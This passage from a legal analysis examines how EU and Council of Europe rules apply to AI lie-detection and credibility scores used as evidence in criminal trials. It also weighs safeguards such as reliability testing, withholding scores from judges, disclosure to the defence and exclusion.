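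The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists voice stress analysis, eye tracking, and software that interprets micro-expressions, body language or speech as examples of tools similar to polygraphs. Under the draft, software that rates a witness by checking her statements against each other and against verified facts counts as evaluating evidence. The draft also treats criminal courts as law enforcement authorities, so lie detectors used in those courts could be high-risk under more than one heading.

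A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

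Under the draft, the status of software that rates the passenger depends on who uses it and what it analyses:

| User | Software that analyses face or voice | Software that analyses a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Police or prosecutors | High-risk | High-risk |
| Court | High-risk | High-risk |
| Expert appointed by the court | High-risk in some cases | High-risk in some cases |
| Private party, or that party's lawyer or expert | High-risk if it infers emotions or intentions | Not high-risk |

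A private party can therefore avoid the high-risk rules by using software that analyses only text. Parties do not act on the court's behalf, and emotion recognition counts as high-risk only if it uses biometric data, such as a face or voice. If the driver's lawyer had the passenger's transcript scored, the Act would not require the developer to document the tool's accuracy, so the judge would have to ask for that information. Prosecutors cannot avoid the rules this way because they count as law enforcement.

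The wording of the output can also affect whether police software counts as a polygraph under the draft. Software that flags changes in tone without drawing conclusions about truthfulness does not, though it may still count as emotion recognition. A developer could therefore label an answer "anomalous" instead of "deceptive", as Lexitas does in its product for lawyers, and leave the officer to infer deception.

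Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its developer intended, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a judge could ask it whether a witness is lying. But under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can become subject to the developer's duties.

A tool stays on the list even if a person reviews its score. The Act exempts some minor tasks, but the Commission does not regard scoring a piece of evidence as one of them. In an example on its AI Act Service Desk, software that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file is exempt only if, among other things, it "does not assess credibility".

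Listing a tool as high-risk does not make it lawful or accurate, and national law can still prohibit it. Developers of police and court tools generally certify their own compliance, so no outside body has to confirm that the software can detect lies.

### What the Act will require, and when

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that users can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

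These rules enable the judge to disagree with the score but do not oblige the judge to examine the passenger's evidence. A judge who understands the software and could override it, but never does, might still comply with Article 14. The duty to assess the evidence comes from the Convention's requirement of full jurisdiction.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here. Systems already on the market by then will be subject to the Act only if their design changes significantly. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force could therefore buy a lie detector in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

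Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, has a different start date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the 2026 regulation left unchanged any date it did not specifically amend. Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so the right seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that defines those does not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

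The driver may face another obstacle because Article 86 covers decisions made by the organisation that uses the system. If the court runs the software and convicts him, he can ask the court to explain the software's role. If the police run it and the judge convicts him, the police did not make the decision and the court did not use the system. Read literally, Article 86 would then give him no right to an explanation from either of them.

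### When one organisation scores and another decides

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in data protection law in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the agency, which would not reveal how it weighted the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

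The Court disagreed. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held that calculating the score is such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score.

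This test suits cases where judges defer to a score, because it depends on how the recipient uses the score and not on who signs the decision. By analogy, a credibility score might count as an automated decision if judges drew strongly on it, even if they remained free to reject it. But SCHUFA did not settle whether this reasoning extends to Directive 2016/680, which applies in criminal cases instead of the GDPR and has its own restriction on solely automated decisions.

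The right also belongs to the person whose data the software analyses, which here is the passenger and not the driver who may go to prison. The ruling would be more useful in a civil trial where a party's own testimony received a score and the court rejected the claim because of that score.

In C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. One suitable method is to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the passenger, that could mean showing whether her score would have been different without a long pause.

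The Court also held that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. A criminal court could use the same procedure for a lie detector even where the GDPR does not apply.

### The Council of Europe's rules

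The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a separate treaty from the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. States that ratify it must seek to prevent AI from undermining judicial independence. They must also ensure that people affected by an important AI system can get enough information to contest decisions made or "substantially informed" by it.

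That phrase covers more than solely automated decisions, so it could apply to a judge who gave the score substantial weight. But Gless points out that the treaty has no explicit provisions on law enforcement's use of AI evidence. The treaty also lets states choose their own measures and created no court to hear individual complaints.

CEPEJ's non-binding *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) are much more specific. CEPEJ is the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. Its guidelines accept that language models may help to collect evidence during an investigation, but advise courts not to delegate the assessment of evidence to the models. Under the guidelines, judges should be able to opt out of AI suggestions and should not have to justify departing from them. Parties should know which parts of a decision AI helped with. Where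 someone's liberty is at stake, AI should provide only technical support.

CEPEJ also recommends starting with pilot projects in simple cases with only documentary evidence, which would exclude any case that depends on whether to believe a witness. In its October 2025 survey, 15 of the 33 countries that replied reported generative AI use in their courts, mostly for summarising documents and other editorial work. None mentioned using it to estimate legal outcomes numerically.

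The guidelines would apply to a language model that rates the passenger's transcript, but not directly to a conventional classifier that analyses her face. The guidelines' reasons for keeping the assessment of evidence with the judge apply equally to both.

Some of CEPEJ's advice is hard to follow. It wants courts to use only models whose internal decision-making can be inspected, which would rule out nearly all current language models. It also wants procedural law to determine when AI is used, so that judges do not have to activate it themselves. That promotes consistency, but a tool that starts automatically may show judges a score before they can opt out.

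### Eight safeguards compared

None of these rules says exactly how a court should handle a credibility score. Legislators and courts could choose among at least eight safeguards:

| Safeguard | Failure it targets | Article 6 duty it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all scores | A weak score influences the verdict | Independent assessment by the tribunal |
| Test reliability before admission | The court relies on an unproven tool | Fair use of evidence |
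| Bar findings based solely or mainly on a score | The score replaces the credibility assessment | Full jurisdiction |
| Record a provisional view first | The score shapes the judge's first impression | Full jurisdiction and immediacy |
| Keep the score from the deciding judge | Anchoring, or a search for confirmation | Independent assessment and immediacy |
| Disclose the score and fund a defence expert | Nobody finds the tool's faults | Adversarial proceedings and equality of arms |
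| Train judges | The judge misunderstands what the score proves | Full jurisdiction |
| Have appeal courts review reliance | Deference goes unnoticed | Reasoned judgment |

### Testing the tool before the trial

A reliability test needs a standard, such as that a flagged witness must be at least 90% likely to be lying. If half of the witnesses tested lie, a lie must be at least 9 times as likely to be flagged as a truthful statement (a likelihood ratio of 9). A tool meets this if it correctly classifies 90% of lies and 90% of truthful statements. If only 20% of witnesses lie, the ratio must be at least 36, which requires about 97% accuracy on both.

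That may be too strict for one piece of evidence among many, since courts admit plenty of weaker evidence, such as the account of a witness who had a poor view. A court could accept a lower ratio if the judge gave the score less weight. It should still require both error rates, measured with the same version of the software on people who resemble the witness.

Such tests need not be enormous. If the tool flags none of 59 honest people, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate of false accusations is below 5%. If it wrongly flags one, they need about 93 people to reach the same conclusion. They would have to repeat the test for witnesses who use an interpreter, for autistic witnesses, and for any other group in which the error rate might differ, which would raise the total number of people needed. The harder task would be finding people whose honesty is certain.

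Judges can apply this kind of test, as an American court did when it excluded Semrau's brain scans. Gless found that European courts tend to admit AI-generated evidence without much scrutiny, so they might not apply such a test unless the law requires it. Spain's police used VeriPol for six years, and early independent testing might have shown much sooner whether it worked.

The main drawback is an extra hearing with experts. In a trial without a jury, a different judge should conduct that hearing so that the judge deciding the case doesn't see an excluded score.

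### When, if ever, should the judge see the score?

Keeping the score from the deciding judge is the surest way to prevent anchoring. The police could still use the score to look for evidence, and the judge would see only what they found. Researchers in the Dane County bail trial withheld an algorithm's output from judges in about half of the cases, so withholding is practical, but the trial did not show that judges decide better without the output.

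A score can influence the judge indirectly, even if the judge never sees it. A prosecutor who has read it may question the passenger more aggressively, and her answers may then sound less convincing. The driver may also need the judge to know about the score, for instance if detectives told the passenger that a computer had caught her lying and she then changed her account. The defence should therefore receive the score and be free to reveal it.

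Before seeing the score, the judge could write down a provisional view of the witness and the reasons for it. Some forensic scientists similarly recommend that fingerprint examiners record the features of the crime-scene mark before looking at the suspect's print. No study appears to have tested this safeguard with judges and credibility scores.

The procedure would at least leave a record of what the judge thought before reading the score. If the judge first believed the passenger but disbelieved her after reading it, the driver could ask what else had changed. Without the earlier note, nobody could tell that the score alone had put her credibility in doubt.

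But the score may still act as an anchor when the judge reconsiders. The judge may also defend the first view just because it is on record, and dismiss a score that deserves attention. If the score agrees with the first view, it may only make the judge more confident. The record would show that the judge reached an independent view and then found support for it, but that support would be worth nothing if the tool had responded to the same signs as the judge.

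A judge who records disbelief before hearing all the evidence may appear to have prejudged the case. The judge should therefore write the note after hearing the other evidence but before seeing the score, so court staff must keep the score out of the file until the note is finished. This adds little work for one disputed witness but a lot in a trial with thirty. Countries would also have to decide whether an appeal court may read the note, since many keep judges' deliberations secret.

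### Limiting how far the score can decide

A rule against deciding credibility solely on a score is easy to state and resembles Belgium's rule on the polygraph. But a judge could easily satisfy it by writing that the passenger hesitated and that the software rated her as deceptive, even though the software may have reacted to the same hesitation.

Extending the rule to findings based "mainly" on a score would close part of this gap but make the limit less clear. The Strasbourg Court faced a similar problem with absent witnesses. In Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom (2011), it held that a conviction based solely or decisively on an absent witness's statement is not automatically unfair, and asked whether other safeguards made up for the difficulties this caused the defence.

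The rule would work better if it required a substantial reason for disbelief that does not depend on how the witness looked or sounded, such as camera footage or a change in the witness's account. There is no direct evidence that such a rule changes what judges do, and it cannot stop a score from making a small contradiction seem important. Its drawback would grow as the tool became more accurate, because the judge might have to disregard a very accurate score for lack of other evidence.

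### Giving the defence the means to object

Disclosure supports most of the other safeguards, because a court cannot test a tool or review a judge's reliance on it if nobody knows the tool was used. It also has some of the better experimental support. In McCabe and colleagues' study, cross-examination removed a brain scan's effect on mock jurors' verdicts, though the result may not hold for judges.

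The defence usually needs an expert to make use of disclosure, because few defence lawyers could work out from a technical file that a tool relies on the lighting. CEPEJ wants all parties to have equal access to the outputs of AI that a court uses, but this does not secure equality of arms if only one side can interpret them.

Hiring an expert for every case would be expensive, and few people may be qualified. Courts could reduce the cost by funding one thorough public examination of each version of a tool, followed by a shorter check of the recording and settings in each case. Any delay should count against the prosecution, which could, for instance, have to proceed without the score if the examination is not ready. A small traffic case would rarely justify the expense, which is a good reason to leave the score out.

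### Can judges learn to resist a score?

CEPEJ recommends training judges to question AI outputs. It warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by a tool's efficiency stops consulting the original sources. Training is easy to introduce, but its effect depends on judges remembering it when they are busy.

Veronika Fikfak, a professor of human rights law at University College London, raised similar doubts in May 2026 when she addressed a group studying how the Strasbourg Court itself uses technology. In her talk, published in the CDDH's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), she said that people can hardly supervise AI recommendations, since some follow them blindly and others automatically dismiss them. In her view, training and warnings help only if they explain how a tool works and what its limits are. She also wants institutions to run experiments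 on how people interact with a tool before introducing it.

The most useful training on credibility scores may be to have judges work through the earlier example of 1,000 witnesses, in which most of those flagged as lying were honest. A general course on using AI might instead lead judges to rely on the scores more. In Pakistan, training on JudgeGPT made judges use it much more, but greater use of a lie detector would not in itself be a success.

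The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The 2026 regulation now requires them only to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge.

### What an appeal court can check

An appeal court can see whether the trial judge answered the objections to the score, refused to look at evidence against it, or confused its accuracy with the probability that the witness lied. It is much less likely to notice a score that influenced the judge but does not appear in the judgment. In the United States, even miscalculated sentencing recommendations affected sentences.

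Appeal courts would therefore need a log of the exact output, the software version, when the judge opened the score and, if the law allows it, the provisional note. They could then send a case back if the score was the only thing that changed between the judge's two views. They should not run the software again and substitute its output for the judge's decision, since they would be repeating the mistake without having heard the witness.

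More intensive review means more appeals and longer judgments. It also comes late, so a driver who wins after fourteen months may already have served his sentence. Such review works best as a check on the other safeguards, because it gives trial judges a reason to take them seriously.

### Exclusion or regulated admission?

The argument for exclusion is that the evidence is too weak to justify the burden of the other safeguards. Today's tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 or less on unfamiliar material, so a flag for deception should rarely change a careful judge's mind. If it does change the verdict, the judge has probably given it too much weight. Exclusion also spares the defence from paying an expert to show that the score is weak evidence.

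Excluding AI scores from evidence does not stop the police from using them to decide whom to press, or a judge from privately asking a chatbot about a transcript. A rule should therefore also cover the judge's own use of AI and keep scores out of the case file. German criminal courts have shown with the polygraph that judges can maintain an exclusion for decades, but this does not show that their findings on witnesses became more accurate.

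Supporters of regulated admission can reply that courts in many European countries weigh all relevant evidence freely, and that a ban implies that judges cannot handle a number. A ban would also deprive the judge of useful information if a tool improved. Even today, when two people disagree about a private event and there is no other evidence, a sound score may be slightly better than the judge's impression. Admitting scores with published error rates would let courts learn which tools work, while a ban gives developers little reason to run the studies that could justify lifting it.

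The arguments favour excluding present lie detection tools, provided that legislators review the exclusion when good studies of real testimony appear. The exclusion need not cover software that finds contradictions between a statement and the documents. The lawyer can put the contradiction to the witness and the judge can read the documents, so the court does not need a score.

### A defendant who wants to use a favourable score

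Excluding a score is hardest to justify when the defendant wants the court to see it. Suppose the 67% tool rates the passenger as truthful and the driver wants to submit the result. If 20% of such witnesses lie, the result lowers the chance that she is lying from 20% to 11%. If the judge was already 90% sure that she was lying, it lowers the chance only to 82%. But the driver needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, not to prove that she is honest, so weak evidence can help him more than it would help the prosecutor.

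A legislator could have good reason to bar the prosecution from using scores while letting the defence use them, since wrongly convicting someone is worse than wrongly acquitting them. Article 6 would not prevent such a rule, though the injured cyclist might reasonably object to a trial in which only one side can use scores to support its witnesses' honesty. A rule that let only the prosecution use scores would be much harder to reconcile with equality of arms.

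The driver's lawyer could also try several tools and submit only the best result. Suppose the lawyer uses four tools, each right 67% of the time, whose errors are unrelated. At least one of them will clear a lying passenger 80% of the time:

1 − 0.67⁴ ≈ 0.80

At least one test will clear an honest passenger about 99% of the time. A favourable report chosen this way therefore lowers the chance that the passenger is lying only from 20% to 17%. A judge who believed it was the only test would put that chance at 11%.

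The court could reduce this problem by requiring the defence to register the tool, the recording and the threshold before the analysis, and by having a neutral expert run it once. The defence would have to decide in advance whether the judge will see the result, whatever it turns out to be. If the lawyer could withhold a bad result, a judge who knew about the registration might guess it from the lawyer's silence, so a different judge would have to keep the register.

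Even then, other defendants could come under pressure to submit scores. If many of them submitted favourable ones, a judge might wonder why this driver had not. An innocent person may have good reasons to refuse, such as a speech impairment that the software handles badly. A law that admits favourable scores should therefore forbid judges to draw any conclusion from the lack of one, though it would be very hard to check whether they obeyed.

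Excluding a favourable score from today's tools probably does not make a trial unfair, because national law governs admissibility and the driver can still call the passenger and present all other evidence that supports her. This would change if a tool were right 95% of the time about real witnesses. A "truthful" rating would then lower the chance that she was lying from 50% to 5%, and a court would need a much stronger reason to exclude it than the unreliability of earlier lie detectors.
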